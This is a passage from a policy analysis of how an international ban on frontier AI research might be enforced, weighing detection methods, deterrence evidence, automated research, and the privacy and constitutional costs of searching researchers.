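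| Intelligence and public sources | Uncertain | Good | Good only if he publishes |
| Interviews | Poor, since the state can hide or coach staff | Good | Possible if officials know his name |
| Searches and inspections | Uncertain, since the state may resist | Good | Possible if officials have evidence |
| Auditors and code review | None | Good | Only through a university |
| Checks on declared chips | Only if the project uses them | Good | Only on rented or shared chips |
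| Limits on releasing models | Poor against theft | Good | Good for models not yet public |

Apart from limits on release, the mechanisms that could affect someone working at home all require officials to suspect that person. Officials could wait for tips and miss most small violations, or they could look for suspects among a very large number of people.

### Would punishment deter people?

Scher relies on most people choosing to obey. He speculatively estimates that a ban would cut effort on frontier research to 1–10% of its earlier level. This estimate depends on how credible enforcement is, and he offers no data from a comparable ban.

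If algorithmic progress slowed in proportion to effort, the threefold reduction in required computing that now takes one year would take ten years at 10% of the effort, or a century at 1%. Research rarely slows in exact proportion, though. The slowdown might be smaller because many researchers currently duplicate one another's work. It might also be larger, because the first people to stop would probably be company employees with access to large clusters, whose experiments are hardest to replace.

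Evidence from ordinary crime suggests that the chance of being caught matters more than the length of the sentence. In the 2013 review that Scher cites, the criminologist Daniel Nagin concluded that more police, or better use of them, consistently deters crime, while lengthening already long sentences has at most a modest effect. Severe penalties can still deter some crime, but the benefit may be small for the severity. Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok estimated in 2007 that California's "three strikes" law reduced felony arrests by 17–20% among people with two strikes, who faced at least 25 years in prison for another felony.

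Suppose one country gives violators a 2% chance of ten years in prison and another gives them a 40% chance of six months. The average punishment per violation is the same:

0.02 × 10 years = 0.4 × 0.5 years = 0.2 years.

Nagin's findings suggest that the second country would deter more people, but it would have to find twenty times as large a share of violators. That is easy at a company with resident auditors and very difficult among people with gaming graphics cards at home.

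Illegal file sharing is a useful comparison because, like independent AI research, people can do it privately on their own computers. In 2009 Sweden made it easier for copyright owners to identify people who shared music and films illegally. Adrian Adermon and Che-Yuan Liang later estimated that internet traffic fell by 16% in the first six months, but the effect then almost disappeared, probably because enforcement was weak. A ban on AI research might also have its greatest effect before people learned how rarely anyone got caught. Professional researchers have more to lose than file sharers, though, including jobs, grants and the chance to publish.

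Threats of punishment at home would do little to stop a secret state project, since its staff would be following their own government's orders. Scher suggests that leaders publicly tell officials to report such projects even if a superior ordered the work. In 1973 the CIA's director gave employees a similar instruction about activities outside the agency's legal powers. Foreign governments would still have to deter the state itself, through sanctions or, in extreme cases, attacks on its data centres.

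Very heavy penalties also discourage lawful work when it is unclear what the ban covers. Someone who wants to compress an existing model might give up the project if a mistake could mean years in prison, even though officials would probably have allowed it.

### When AI systems do the research

The mechanisms aimed at people depend on experts being scarce. A secret project needs some of the few thousand people with the right experience, and rivals may notice if those experts disappear from public life. Barnett says this helps inspectors, but warns that researchers could move to countries that refuse to cooperate.

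If AI systems could do the research, a state would not need to recruit these experts. It would also need fewer people who might later talk, so whistleblowers would become less useful against states, the actors they are best suited to expose. Scher says most AI research and development would then require only computing power. Unmonitored chips would become inspectors' main concern.

Those chips would be hard to find because running a model takes far fewer of them than training one. Koopmanschap and Barten's estimate leaves about a million frontier AI chips unaccounted for worldwide. Divided into groups of eight, they would make

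1,000,000 ÷ 8 = 125,000 groups,

each about as large as a well-equipped academic group's server. Not every group could run the best models, and most owners would have no interest in banned research. But inspectors could no longer concentrate on a few thousand known experts.

AI researchers would still need to test their ideas. If the benefits of the best methods appear only in large experiments, as Gundlach and colleagues found for the Transformer, a hidden project with a few chips would make limited progress. Scher notes that researchers disagree about how much a shortage of computing power would hold back automated research.

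Scher thinks that monitoring AI systems would raise fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring people. This is reasonable when inspectors check a declared data centre running its operator's own projects, but less convincing when a person uses an AI model for private work, because anyone who reads the model's instructions and answers also reads that person's work. If the model runs on a home computer, officials would have to enter the home or access the computer to monitor it.

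Barnett would therefore prevent companies from training such models. Training normally creates many copies of a model's weights, and nobody has found a way to prove that a developer has deleted them all. He and Scher both conclude that governments should act before AI can automate research, but this is hard to plan for because nobody knows how to tell in advance when that will be.

### The cost to people who break no rule

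Most of the people officials checked would have done nothing wrong. In the United States, their main protection would be the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches and usually requires a warrant based on evidence about a particular person or place. Owning powerful graphics cards would not normally be enough evidence for a warrant. Mark and Scher's study of American law has no section on searches.

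The Supreme Court has applied this rule to heat readings, which an inspector of home computers would want. In 1992 federal agents used a thermal camera on Danny Kyllo's house in Oregon and detected heat from lamps for growing marijuana. The Court ruled in 2001 that they had needed a warrant. Electricity records are less protected. In 2018 a federal appeals court held that a city had searched its residents' homes by recording their power use every 15 minutes, but that it could do so to run the grid. The judges warned that they might rule differently if police had easier access to the data. A server with eight H100s running day and night uses about eight times as much electricity as an average American house, so such records could reveal one in a home, though they would reveal little about someone with two gaming cards.

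Police also need a warrant to search an arrested person's phone or to obtain a week of its location records. The Constitution protects bank records less strongly, and those could show who had bought or rented chips. It barely protects foreigners abroad, so American agencies could watch a researcher in Berlin more freely than one in Boston.

International inspectors in the United States would have to respect limits on searches. When the Senate approved the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997, it required the government to get a criminal search warrant before a challenge inspection if the site's owner refused consent. An AI treaty would probably need a similar condition, which would slow inspections but protect private homes and laboratories from searches based only on a rival country's suspicion.

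Companies have less protection from searches than people do in their homes. Inspectors can enter some closely regulated businesses without a warrant, although in 2015 the Supreme Court said it had recognised only four such industries: liquor sales, gun dealing, mining and automobile junkyards. Congress could try to add AI development to that list, or let judges issue warrants for inspections that follow a general plan, without evidence of a crime. Either approach would suit data centres much better than homes.

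Monitoring software on a researcher's laptop could expose students' grades, confidential peer reviews and private messages as well as code. In 2017 the European Court of Human Rights ruled in favour of a Romanian engineer whose employer had read his messages. It said that national courts must check whether employers gave proper warning and had good reasons for such monitoring. Scher suggests that software could analyse the data automatically and show inspectors only what they need. This would reduce the intrusion, but researchers would have to trust the software and whoever controls it.

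Interviews demand less of each person but could still cause harm. Under the draft treaty, American and Chinese officials would question researchers from any member country, possibly with an observer from the researcher's own government. The observer could prevent mistreatment, but could also frighten the researcher into silence. An American could refuse to give answers that might incriminate him, unless the government promised not to use them against him, but researchers in some other countries could not safely refuse.

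Review before publication would affect the most work. The AI conference NeurIPS received more than 20,000 papers in 2025. If an automated check wrongly stopped 2% of them, officials would have to examine over 400 harmless papers from that conference alone. A doctoral student whose paper was delayed by a few months could lose credit for a discovery. In the United States, compulsory review would also be a prior restraint, so even a fast and accurate system would face a serious constitutional challenge.

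Scher acknowledges that governments could misuse the mechanisms for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. Under the draft, inspectors must protect confidential information, but the treaty's technical body must pass everything it receives, unfiltered, to Washington and Beijing. A French researcher who submitted an unpublished idea to prove that it was lawful would therefore disclose it to the two governments most able to use it.
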